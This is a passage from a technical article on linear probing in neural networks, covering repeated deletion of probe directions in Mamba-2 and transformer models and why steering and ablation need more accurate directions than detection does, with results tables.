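The choice of probe matters in this example. The difference of means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). In general, removing the direction of the exact difference between two class means makes the means equal, so every linear score has the same average in both classes. In practice, the means are estimated from a limited number of examples, so removing the estimated direction leaves part of the difference.

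To remove more, *Refit the Probe* trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until new probes are no better than chance or it has deleted 100 directions. As a control, it deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives averages over four training runs. Loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears. Mamba-2 is a recurrent alternative to the transformer.

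| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Odd or even | Transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

On the first two tasks, deleting a single direction caused a loss of at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the models barely used the information the probes found. A smaller deletion is more informative for the bracket task, because removing 100 of 128 dimensions damages the model whatever they contain. Deleting 32 directions caused a loss of 83% when they were the probe's and 4% when they were random.

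One Mamba network trained on the odd-or-even task was a clear exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy, yet the model performed as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, which this method doesn't remove. Deletion was also incomplete in larger pretrained models, where probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

A refitted probe needs a held-out test like any other, because ablation removes only one dimension and hardly changes the load.

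### Steering and ablation need a better direction than detection

A detector can work well with a partly wrong direction if the signal is strong. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* defines steering as adding a multiple of the direction to the activation. The wrong part therefore changes the activation too, and later layers take the whole activation as input.

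The difference-of-means probe shows how much the requirements differ. If the probe's direction has cosine ρ with η, moving the activation along it far enough to shift it one unit along η also moves it √(1 − ρ²)/ρ units in other directions. Ablating the probe's direction leaves a signal of strength s√(1 − ρ²) for a new probe to find. The table gives the results for s = 4 and d = 4,096, with equal variances.

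| Examples n | Cosine with η | Accuracy as a detector | Unwanted change per unit of steering | Best new probe after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 83% | 4 | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.45 | 96% | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 0.71 | 99.8% | 1 | 99.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.97 | over 99.9% | 0.25 | 83% |
| 64,000 | 0.998 | over 99.9% | 0.06 | 60% |

A probe trained on 64 examples detects the concept very well, but ablating its direction removes only a fifth of the squared signal. The probe must be trained on a thousand times as many examples before ablating its direction lowers the best new probe's accuracy to 60%. Ablating the 64-example probe's direction should therefore barely reduce the model's performance, even if the model relies heavily on the concept.

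When activations vary more in some directions than in others, the averaging error in a steering vector is largest in the directions where they vary most. Steering with that vector can then push the model hard along a dominant direction that has nothing to do with the concept. The error may do little harm if it is spread thinly over thousands of directions that don't affect later layers.

Successful steering also doesn't show which direction, if any, is the model's own representation of a trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that geometrically distinct vectors, including ones with perpendicular components added, reliably shifted behaviour in much the same way.
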